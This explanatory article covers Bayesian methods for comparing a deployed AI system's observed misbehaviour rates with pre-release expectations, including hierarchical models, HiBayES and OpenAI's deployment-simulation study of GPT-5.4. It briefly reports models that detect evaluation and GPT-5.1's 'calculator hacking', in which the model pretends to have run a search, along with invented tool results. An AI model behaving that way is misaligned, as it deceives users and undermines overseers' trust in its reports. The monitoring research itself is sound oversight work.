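# Tracking how a deployed AI system behaves against what was expected before release

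## How an expected rate is updated by observations

Before releasing an AI system, its developers test it and estimate how often it will misbehave. After release, they can carry out post-deployment monitoring, which means checking a sample of real use and counting the misbehaviour they find. This is useful largely because comparing the count with the estimate informs the decision to leave the system running, investigate it or withdraw it. Bayesian statistics provides a way to make the comparison by assigning a probability distribution to the unknown frequency of misbehaviour and revising it as observations arrive.

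Testing alone cannot establish how a system behaves in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons: developers run most tests in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, real users do things that no test includes, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Early observations cannot establish it either, because a behaviour that occurs a few times per 100,000 replies may by chance appear five times in the first week or not at all.

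In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer the openings of real past conversations. They used its answers to forecast how common each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be, then compared the forecasts with measurements from actual use. Each forecast was a single number. Combining a forecast with later counts also requires an estimate of how uncertain the forecast is.

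### Updating one rate

A rate is how often a behaviour occurs per unit of use, for example per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one reply by the model) or per million miles driven. The true rate can't be observed directly, only the number of events in some amount of use. The prior is the probability distribution for the unknown rate before taking the new observations into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior at each possible rate is proportional to the prior at that rate multiplied by the probability of the observed data if that rate were the true one. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the rate with 95% probability under the prior or posterior used to calculate it.

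For counts of events the calculation is short. Let λ be the true rate per unit of use, and suppose that monitors check n units and find y events. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, y follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of the observed count is proportional to λ^y · e^(−nλ). For the prior, take a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. Multiplying the two expressions gives

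λ^(a+y−1) · e^(−(b+n)λ),

which is again a gamma distribution, with a + y in place of a and b + n in place of b. The posterior mean is therefore (a + y)/(b + n).

Updating adds the observed events *y* to *a* and the observed units of use *n* to *b*, so the prior is equivalent to having seen *a* events in *b* units of use. The amount of this imaginary data is called the prior weight. CRAN's *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate*, a tutorial in the public archive of packages for the statistical language R, writes the posterior mean as a weighted average, in which the prior mean *a*/*b* has weight *b*/(*b* + *n*) and the raw rate *y*/*n* has weight *n*/(*b* + *n*). The standard deviation of a gamma distribution is its mean divided by √*a*, so *a* also determines how vague the prior is. A prior equivalent to 4 events has a standard deviation of half its mean, and one equivalent to 100 events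 has a standard deviation of a tenth of its mean.

A similar rule applies when each observation is a success or a failure, such as one test prompt that the model either handles properly or does not. The prior is then a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. The reading notes *Conjugate families* (2022) state that a Beta(α, β) prior becomes Beta(α + y, β + n − y) after y events in n trials. The updated mean is (α + y)/(α + β + n), so the prior affects the mean as much as α + β trials would. (Some authors subtract 2 from α + β so that a flat prior counts as no data.) For rare events, the two rules give almost the same answer.

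An invented example shows how weight shifts from the prior to the data. A developer expects 2 events per 100,000 turns and gives this expectation the same weight as an observation of 4 events in 200,000 turns, so a = 4 and b = 2, with b measured in units of 100,000 turns. The developer has agreed in advance to investigate once the probability that the rate exceeds 3 per 100,000 turns passes 90%.

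| | Turns checked | Events | Posterior mean, per 100,000 | 95% credible interval | Prior's share of the weight | Probability that the rate exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | none | none | 2.0 | 0.5 to 4.4 | 100% | 15% |
| Week 1 | 100,000 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 5.3 | 67% | 46% |
| Week 2 | 200,000 | 9 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 5.4 | 40% | 75% |
| Week 3 | 300,000 | 14 | 4.0 | 2.7 to 5.5 | 25% | 93% |

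The raw weekly rates hardly differ (5.0, 4.5 and 4.7), but the developer has reason to investigate only in the third week, because by then the accumulated evidence outweighs the prior. The final row would be the same if the weeks came in a different order or if all 28 events and 600,000 turns were added in one step.

The result depends heavily on the weight given to the prior. If the developer had treated the same expectation as worth 40 events in 2 million turns, the posterior mean after three weeks would be 2.6 and the probability of a rate above 3 only about 12%, so overconfidence before release would have prevented an alarm. Twenty-eight events would also have been very surprising under that prior. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, and researchers have developed methods for handling it in clinical trials.

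Events in AI use often come in clusters, since one user or one long conversation can produce a dozen of them. The Poisson formula assumes that events are independent, so it then overstates how much information a count provides. Counting affected conversations instead of affected turns removes part of the problem.

### Sharing evidence between groups

Few systems have a single rate of misbehaviour, because the rate differs by type of misbehaviour, user segment, model version and, for driverless cars, city. Each unit with its own rate is called a group, and there are three ways to estimate the rates of several groups. No pooling estimates each group's rate from its own data alone. Complete pooling merges all the data and gives every group the same rate. Partial pooling estimates each group's rate from both its own data and the other groups' data, weighting each source by how informative it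 is.

The *Bayes Rules!* textbook chapter *(Normal) Hierarchical Models without Predictors* uses popularity scores for 350 songs by 44 artists to show the weaknesses of the two extremes, complete pooling and no pooling. Complete pooling predicts a score of about 58 for the next song by any artist, although Beyoncé's songs average 70 and those of the rapper Mia X average 13. No pooling predicts 13 for Mia X's next song based on only four songs, and it cannot make a prediction for an artist outside the sample. This second weakness is serious for monitoring, because new user segments and model versions keep appearing.

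The standard formula for partial pooling assumes two normal distributions. Each group's raw rate scatters around its true rate with a sampling variance v, which is smaller the more data the group has. The true rates scatter around a common value with a between-group variance τ², and τ is the between-group spread. The best estimate for a group is then

common value + w × (raw rate − common value), where w = τ²/(τ² + v).

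The weight w is the share of a group's deviation from the common value that remains in the updated rate. Moving the rate from its raw value towards the common value is called shrinkage. Actuaries use weights of the same form, which they call credibility, to set insurance premiums.

The next table applies the formula to four invented user segments. All rates are per 100,000 turns. The common value is 4.0 or close to it, except under the widest spread, where it rises to 4.7. The sampling variance is 4.0 divided by the number of turns, counted in units of 100,000.

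| Segment | Turns checked | Events | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling, spread 0.1 | Partial pooling, spread 1 | Partial pooling, spread 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 2,000,000 | 89 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Coursework | 1,000,000 | 33 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Coding | 400,000 | 9 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Health questions | 100,000 | 9 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

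When the spread is near zero, w is near zero for every segment and partial pooling becomes complete pooling. When the spread is large, w approaches 1 and each segment keeps roughly its raw rate. In between, w depends on how much data each segment has. With a spread of 1, general chat keeps 83% of its deviation from the common value, while health questions keep 20%, because nine events in 100,000 turns are weak evidence. A fifth segment with no data would start from the common value, with an uncertainty at least as large as the spread.

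Efron and Morris (1975) tested shrinkage on real data in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after each player's first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. On a scale that gives all players the same sampling variance, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56. Shrinking each average towards the group mean, keeping only 21% of its deviation from that mean, reduced the total error to 5.01 and gave a more accurate prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

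Their second example has samples of unequal size, as deployed systems do. For each of 36 cities in El Salvador, it takes the observed number of cases of the infection toxoplasmosis, subtracts the expected number, and divides by the expected number. The city with the highest raw figure was 29% above expectation, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Its updated estimate was only 3.5%, which moved it from first to twelfth. The city in second place had a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate moved from 21% to 19%. A monitoring team that ranks segments by raw rate will tend to send its investigators to the smallest segments.

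Shrinkage reduces the total error, but it can increase the error for a single group. Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the sample, had a raw average of .400. Shrinkage lowered it to .290, and he batted .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris calculate that for one unusual player among 18, the expected squared error can be more than four times that of the raw average. This is awkward for safety work, since the unusual group is often the one that monitoring is meant to find. Efron and Morris suggest capping how far any estimate may move from its raw value. One such cap reduced the worst case from 4.60 to 1.52 times the raw average's error and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error.

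### Which groups belong together, and how much they differ

Partial pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand indicates which will have the higher rate. Formally, swapping the groups' labels would leave the joint prior unchanged. Exchangeable groups may still turn out to have very different rates. Clemente did not meet this condition, because Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptional. They included him partly to make the test harder. Similarly, if testers had found before release that a model handled health questions badly, it would be wrong to shrink that segment's estimated rate towards the general rate.

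Analysts usually build prior knowledge into the model and pool only what it leaves unexplained. In the toxoplasmosis data, cities with older populations should have more infections, so the analysts calculated an expected number for each city from its residents' ages and pooled only the relative deviations. For an AI system, analysts can forecast the rate of each kind of misbehaviour separately and treat the forecast errors as exchangeable, which is far more plausible than treating the rates themselves as exchangeable.

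The invented table gave the between-group spread. In practice it has to be estimated, and the data provide some information about it because raw rates vary between groups through both sampling noise and real differences. Subtracting the variance that noise would produce from the observed variance leaves an estimate of τ². In the baseball data, the squared deviations of the 18 averages, in units of the sampling variance, add up to about 19 (a calculation from the published shrinkage factor), while luck alone would give 17 on average. Shrinkage removed most of the apparent difference between players because nearly all of it was noise.

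Empirical Bayes estimates the spread from the data and then treats that single estimate as known. A full hierarchical model instead puts priors on both the common value and the spread, and averages over the values that remain plausible given the data. For counts, the model has three layers: a distribution for the events given each group's rate, a common gamma distribution for the rates, and a prior for the parameters of that gamma distribution.

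The difference matters when there are few groups. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, fits full hierarchical models to the same 18 players. In one model, the prior weight of the group in each player's estimate has an 80% credible interval from about 25 to more than 200 turns at bat. At the lower end, a player's own 45 turns count about twice as much as the group, and at the upper end about a fifth as much. With only 18 players, the model could therefore estimate the group's weight only to within a factor of roughly ten. The estimates also depended on the shape of the common distribution. Clemente's was .32 with a beta distribution and .29 with a normal distribution on the log odds.

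Empirical Bayes ignores uncertainty about the spread between groups, so its intervals tend to be too narrow. It can even estimate the spread as exactly zero, which gives every group the same rate and hides any outlier. This matters little with dozens of groups, but with four or five the full Bayesian model is safer. Its results will then depend visibly on the prior for the spread, so an analyst should try more than one.

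### Four reasons for a gap

An observed rate can differ from the expected one because of chance, a wrong expectation, changes in how the system is used, or faulty measurement. The update formulas properly handle only the first two, because they assume a single stable rate and accurate counts.

Chance is the easiest explanation to assess, because the prior implies a probability for every possible count. In the three-week example, five or more events in the first week had a probability of about 9%, which is no reason for concern. A three-week total of 28 or more had a probability of about 3%. If the rate had been known to be exactly 2, that probability would have been below one in 10,000, so a forecast without a stated uncertainty makes almost any gap look like a fault. Gaps due to chance also shrink as data accumulate, while those due to a wrong expectation persist. The posterior will eventually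 correct a wrong rate, but the developer based the release decision on that rate and may need to reconsider it.

Changed use can raise the overall rate while the model behaves as before. Suppose the raw rates in the table of segments are the true ones, and health questions grow from 100,000 turns to a million while the other segments stay the same size. The overall rate rises from 4.0 to 5.0, although no segment's rate has changed. Comparing rates within segments, or reweighting them to the old mix, reveals this. Williams and colleagues tested for this more directly by rerunning their simulation of GPT-5.4 on conversations from that model's own period of use, so a change in traffic could not explain any remaining difference from the measured rate. For the kinds of misbehaviour with the largest forecast errors, most of the error remained. They traced it mainly to differences between the simulated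 environment and the real one, which better engineering could partly remove.

Faulty measurement is the hardest of the four to detect from the counts. A deployed chatbot produces so many turns that the labels usually come from a judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs, and judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless turn in 20,000 adds 5 events per 100,000, more than the whole true rate in the invented table. Using the same judge before and after release, as Williams and colleagues did, partly cancels a constant error when the two rates are compared, but both rates still misstate how often the behaviour occurs. More traffic does not help, because the posterior only narrows around the wrong value. The remedy is to have people relabel a sample of the judge's verdicts, including turns that it passed as harmless.

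## Forming the expectation from test results: the UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical model

A prior for how often a deployed system will misbehave usually starts from tests the developer ran before release. To turn the test results into an expected rate, analysts first estimate a rate for each kind of task, with a realistic estimate of the uncertainty. They then weight those rates by how often each kind of task comes up in real use.

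### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

Evaluators often run a model several times on each task, because the same prompt can produce different outcomes. They usually test several models on the same tasks. The tasks fall into subdomains, such as basic Python exercises, and the subdomains into domains, such as coding. Results from the same task, subdomain or domain resemble each other. A model that has failed a task once will probably fail it again, so a second run on that task provides less information than a first run on a new one.

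Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average success rate over M tasks with N runs each:

variance = τ²/M + q/(M × N)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks, and q is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second term. In their simulated example, 20 tasks have true success probabilities scattered evenly between 0 and 1, and each task gets 20 runs. The average success rate is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. An analyst who treated the 400 runs as independent would report a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%, instead of 34% to 63%.

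By the same formula, raising the number of runs per task from 20 to 100 would cut the standard error by only about 4%, whereas 400 runs on 400 different tasks would bring it down to 2.5 points. More runs are enough when the result only has to apply to the tasks in the test. But an expectation about deployment always concerns new tasks, and as Milletarì and Kundu note, no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

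### The HiBayES model

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a statistical framework for nested results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies it to capability tests, where each answer is right or wrong. The same equations work for misbehaviour if "misbehaved" replaces "correct".

Their version for comparing language models has one layer for each level of the tree:

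- number correct ~ Binomial(n, p), for n questions in a subdomain
- log(p/(1 − p)) = subdomain effect
- subdomain effect ~ Normal(domain effect, σ_subdomain)
- domain effect ~ Normal(model effect, σ_model-to-domain)
- model effect ~ Normal(μ, σ_model)
- μ ~ Normal(0, 1), and each σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

The second line converts probabilities to log odds, which can take any value and so can be modelled with normal distributions. Each σ is the spread between groups, and its prior is the positive half of a normal distribution with scale 0.1. Software draws thousands of samples from the joint posterior, which give an estimate and an interval at every level at once.

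In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions once each. HiBayES estimates the model's success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues stress that these intervals are wider than conventional error bars, but their chart compares 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error. A conventional 95% interval for coding, calculated from the same counts, runs from 44% to 50%. With this many questions and one answer to each, using a hierarchical model hardly changes the result.

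The hierarchical model changes the estimates a great deal when data are scarce, because the prior for the spread then strongly influences them. A spread of 0.1 in log odds amounts to 2 or 3 percentage points near 50%, while coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8 in log odds. Thousands of questions easily override the prior, but 20 per domain would not. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, the published priors would almost eliminate the 40-point gap, giving estimates of roughly 63% and 65% (calculated from the first example's equations). Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the priors before fitting the model, which should expose the problem.

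Coding and reasoning may not be exchangeable. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pools results only across subdomains within a domain. An assessor should be able to learn something about failures in C++ from failures in Python, but little about failures on legal questions. This is the more cautious choice for safety tests, because good results in other domains can't offset a bad result in one.

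### Comparing models with few data

Luettgau and colleagues compare two language models using their 95% intervals. They count the models as different if the intervals are separate, treat a partial overlap as inconclusive, and count the models as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The equivalence rule is unsafe with small samples, since ten answers can produce an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. It is better to compute the posterior for the difference between the two rates, and from it the probability that the difference exceeds some margin that matters.

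Choosing between statistical models is a separate task, for which the institute uses the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). WAIC estimates how well a model would predict new data by taking its fit to the observed data and subtracting a penalty for its effective number of parameters.

Their third example uses both tools on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty. Four language models attempted the tasks, with ten runs per task, and two of them (o1 and o3-mini) ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model handles such extremes badly, so Luettgau and colleagues added a layer in which each task's success probability comes from a beta distribution. This beta-binomial model had the best WAIC. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek also found that a beta-binomial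 fitted repeated runs markedly better, on a mathematics test and a test of tool use.

The estimated effects show that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hard tasks. The WAIC comparison is less clear, because the statistical model without reasoning effort also lacked the beta layer, and either omission could explain its worse score.

Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This matters because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The GAIA example only partly supports the claim because each task had ten runs but the whole dataset had 11,650. It shows pooling across tasks with few runs each, within a large evaluation.

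*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, looked at small samples more directly. It compares HiBayES-style models with three alternatives: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, and a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters of related results to account for the nesting. The methods that ignored the nesting gave biased estimates and could show spurious differences between models. The cluster bootstrap avoided this mistake, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

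This helps anyone who has to set an expectation from a small test. But a strong prior also keeps an estimate steady when it is wrong, so steadiness does not prove that the estimates are right.

### Borrowing from earlier systems

A developer can also base the prior on how other systems performed. Two studies from late 2026 tested this, with very different results.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether an AI system will succeed on items from a new benchmark, using at most 31 of the system's results on that benchmark. It uses a beta prior whose mean came from 17.7 million public test results. The prior has a concentration of two, so it counts as much as two observations and has only 6% of the weight in the predicted success rate after 31 results.

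They tested the method on 79 system-benchmark pairs, with eight random selections of items for each. They scored its predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. With no results from the new benchmark, the borrowed prior scored 0.253, slightly worse than always predicting 50%. With 31 results, the method scored 0.174.

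The borrowed mean did not improve the average score. Across all sample sizes, the method scored 0.2003, and a prior centred on 50% with the same weight scored 0.1996. The nearly 18 million earlier results behind the borrowed mean warranted about as much weight as two new results. Giving it more weight made the score worse, at 0.209 with a weight of 8 observations and 0.229 with 32. The borrowed mean did not help partly because 46 of the 79 pairs had no usable record for the particular system and fell back on a general average, which was close to 50% anyway. A system's average over unrelated benchmarks is also a poor guide to how it will do on the next one.

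The centred prior would not suit rare misbehaviour, because after 31 runs with no events the estimated rate would still be 3%, or 3,000 per 100,000.

Earlier results are far more useful when they cover the same tasks. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, worked with four versions of SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair faults in real software. They ran a new agent on 10% of the tasks and estimated its score on all of them, using a table of which tasks other agents had solved. Their method has three parts:

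- It puts tasks into one group if exactly the same agents solved them. Within a group the tasks are exchangeable, and the new agent has one unknown success rate.
- The prior for that rate is a beta distribution, centred on a prediction from the new agent's general ability and its pattern of strengths.
- After every result, the method updates all the rates and picks the next task from the group that should most reduce the uncertainty about the full score.

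| Version of SWE-bench | Tasks | Average error, random 10% of tasks (points) | Average error, HSPR (points) | Share of tasks that all reference agents failed | New agents' success on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 300 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 24.6% | 0.9% |
| Verified | 500 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Full | 2,294 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 41.3% | 1.8% |
| Pro | 730 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 36.7% | 2.1% |

About half of the gain came from choosing tasks well. When Chen and colleagues kept the estimation method but picked tasks at random, the average error across the four versions rose from 1.7 to 3.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the plain random samples in the table. Removing the uncertainty about group rates raised the average error only to 1.8 points, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Including the uncertainty clearly helped on Full, where it cut the error from 1.3 to 0.7 points, but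 slightly hurt on Lite and Pro.

The last two columns matter for safety. On Full and Pro, new agents solved about 2% of the tasks that every reference agent had failed. Assuming they would solve none would lower the estimated score on Full by about 0.8 points (a calculation from the table), which is as large as HSPR's average error. Because the method leaves these rates uncertain, it used 13% of its runs on Full to check such tasks, compared with 0.2% without that uncertainty. Similarly, the prior should give a low probability to a harmful behaviour that no earlier model has shown, but testers should still look for it.

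However, Chen and colleagues obtained these new agents by splitting the existing agents for each version into four sets and treating each set in turn as new, with the other three as references. Some predictions therefore relied on agents released after the one being predicted, and some new agents may have shared an underlying language model with a reference agent. A release that differs more from earlier agents than these did from their references could depart further from the old pattern.

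### From test rates to a rate in use

Every overall score depends on how much weight each type of task gets. Averaging Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results over all questions gives 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning because 84% of the questions were reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the model's overall performance midway between the two domains, as if people used it equally for both. Neither figure predicts success in a product that people use mainly for coding.

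Software engineers call the mix of demands on a system its operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make it an explicit part of the calculation, whereas HiBayES leaves it implicit. The expected rate is

W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + …

where p is the rate in a domain and W is that domain's share of use.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to harmful requests. For each category of request, the paper multiplies the share of test prompts that Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse by the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four published results don't follow from this formula, so the table below recalculates all four. It also adds an invented second service, a homework helper for teenagers.

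| Category | Not refused in tests | Requests per 100,000, WildChat | Expected non-refusals per 100,000 | Requests per 100,000, homework helper | Expected non-refusals per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 50 | 1.1 | 200 | 4.4 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 140 | 6.9 | 140 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 790 | 153 | 200 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5,930 | 901 | 500 | 76 |
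| Total | | 6,910 | about 1,060 | 1,040 | about 126 |

The same model with the same test results has an expected total eight times lower in the second service, but its expected rate for self-harm is four times higher. A developer who used the first total as the expectation for the homework helper would be reassured by a count well below it, and could miss self-harm, the category that matters most there. Developers should therefore keep a separate expectation for each category and use the total as a supplement.

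A prior needs an uncertainty as well as an expected rate. If the domain estimates are independent, the variance of the weighted rate is the sum of W² times each domain's variance, so a heavily used domain with few test tasks contributes most of it. An analyst can then choose the gamma prior with the same mean and standard deviation as the weighted rate. For the homework helper, a standard deviation of half the mean gives the prior the same weight as observing 4 events in about 3,200 turns.

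Even that may be overconfident, because weighting corrects the balance between categories but assumes that the test prompts within each category resemble real requests. They may not, since test writers often aim for difficult or blatant cases. Williams and colleagues avoid this assumption by replaying real conversations.

### When the mix is uncertain

Before release, analysts must also guess what share of requests will fall into each category. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes bounds for this share. If m of M logged requests belong to a category, its expected share lies between m/(s + M) and (m + s)/(s + M), where s is the prior weight. With 20 health questions among 100 requests and s = 2, the bounds are 19.6% and 21.6%. These bounds cover only the choice of prior. Sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about 8 percentage points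 either side of 20%, so an analyst should include both.

In the case study, three language models read the official hazard statements for chemicals and decide by majority vote. The researchers assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single hazard statement, and estimated the voting system's failure rate at 3.6% to 6.2%. This range, too, reflects only different priors. When they varied that share between 5% and 35%, the range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so the evidence about the models seemed to limit the estimate's precision more than the mix of requests did.

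But that evidence consisted of ten runs on each of only nine substances, and the calculation had treated the runs as independent. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the range became 4.8% to 40.7%. Uncertainty about the mix mattered much less than the error of counting repeated runs as new evidence.

The mix is also easier to correct after release than the rates. A developer can sort a few days of traffic by type of request and estimate the shares of the common categories fairly precisely, long before enough misbehaviour has accumulated to update the rates. If the developer has kept the test rates separate by domain, they can recalculate the expectation with the observed mix and compare the first counts with that figure instead of the original guess.

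## OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 and what happened after release

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), the governance researcher Alan Chan proposed testing how well AI developers can predict what their models will do. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer receives a model's results on one set of tests and predicts its results on a second set, which the developer may not run. If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. A regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

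The second set of tests stands in for deployment. This gives a score in time to affect the release decision, but the new tests may differ from real use in the same ways as the old ones. Williams and colleagues went further and scored forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 against real conversations.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
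2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real one as closely as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and count how many replies the judge flags. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

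GPT-5 Thinking was the judge and labelled only the last reply in each conversation. The forecasts therefore predict this judge's labels, including the mistaken ones. The method also leaves out how users would respond to the new model's replies, but in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 are disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine are deception or related behaviour, such as inventing tool results. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and use through other companies'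 software, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

The audit in step 3 was tested on one real behaviour, "calculator hacking", which GPT-5.1 had introduced. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers later simulated that release and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour in advance. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

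### What the researchers knew when they made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests publicly, then revised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Thinking, with forecasts for 11 kinds of disallowed content |
| 6 March | The researchers register forecasts for all 20 kinds |
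| 12 to 26 March | Users hold the conversations that provide the observed rates |
| 20 April | The researchers register new forecasts from an improved simulation |
| 21 April | They look at the observed rates for the first time |
| Later | They correct two errors in the baselines |

The paper describes the 6 March registration as coming before release, but *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 5 March as the release date. The paper's measurement period, which was to begin seven days after release, also implies 5 March. The one-day discrepancy matters little, because nobody on the team had seen the outcomes by 6 March.

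More importantly, the main results use the forecasts of 20 April, more than six weeks after release. The amendment changed the forecasts but kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses and tests. The researchers made these forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but after deployment, so anything they had heard about the model during its first weeks of use could still have influenced them. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the whole analysis was retrospective.

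The forecasts that OpenAI published at release were less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, implies a fall in the harassment rate from 55.9 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 46.6 for GPT-5.4. In the later measurements, the rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4. The card's figures give the correct direction of change for only four of the 11 kinds of content (a calculation from the two documents), although some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

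A likely reason is that the card compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies with what appear to be GPT-5.2's real ones. If a simulation produces too little misbehaviour, this comparison makes any new model look like an improvement. OpenAI had concluded that very significant increases were unlikely, but five of the 20 rates more than doubled, though four of those five remained below 40 per 100,000.

### Predicting the direction of change

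For a release decision, the simplest useful forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this test set for its system cards. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, for a total of 27 changes in rate.

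| Size of the change in the observed rate | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation was clearly better at predicting large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. The only large change the simulation got wrong was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the observed rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

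Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. No model failed any extremism prompt, so the test could not show a change in either direction. A large enough random sample of real conversations avoids this problem, but the extremism counts are tiny. GPT-5.2's observed rate of 0.8 per 100,000 corresponds to one or two replies in about 200,000 conversations.

GPT-5.4 was the only release with blinded forecasts. The simulation and Challenging Prompts each predicted the direction of change correctly in seven of nine cases. For the four large changes, the simulation was correct on all four and Challenging Prompts was correct on two. Most of the evidence for the simulation's advantage therefore comes from the retrospective analyses.

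### Predicting the rate

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale across the three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common from the rare will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the observed rates is 0.88 for the simulated rates and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's observed rates (calculated from the published figures), so assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 was almost as good by this measure.

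Williams and colleagues registered a stricter comparison. If the forecast rate is p and the judge flags K of N replies, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N.

The score is the negative log-probability of the observed labels under the forecast, averaged over replies, so lower is better. To avoid forecasts of exactly zero, the researchers calculated rates from counts as (K + ½)/(N + 1), the posterior mean under a beta prior with the weight of one observation.

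They then took the difference between the simulation's score and a simpler forecast's score for each kind of misbehaviour, and averaged the differences. To get a p-value, they recalculated the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on these differences. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual average.

| Version of the analysis | Kinds forecast better than by GPT-5.2's rate | p-value | Kinds forecast better than by Challenging Prompts | p-value |
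|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

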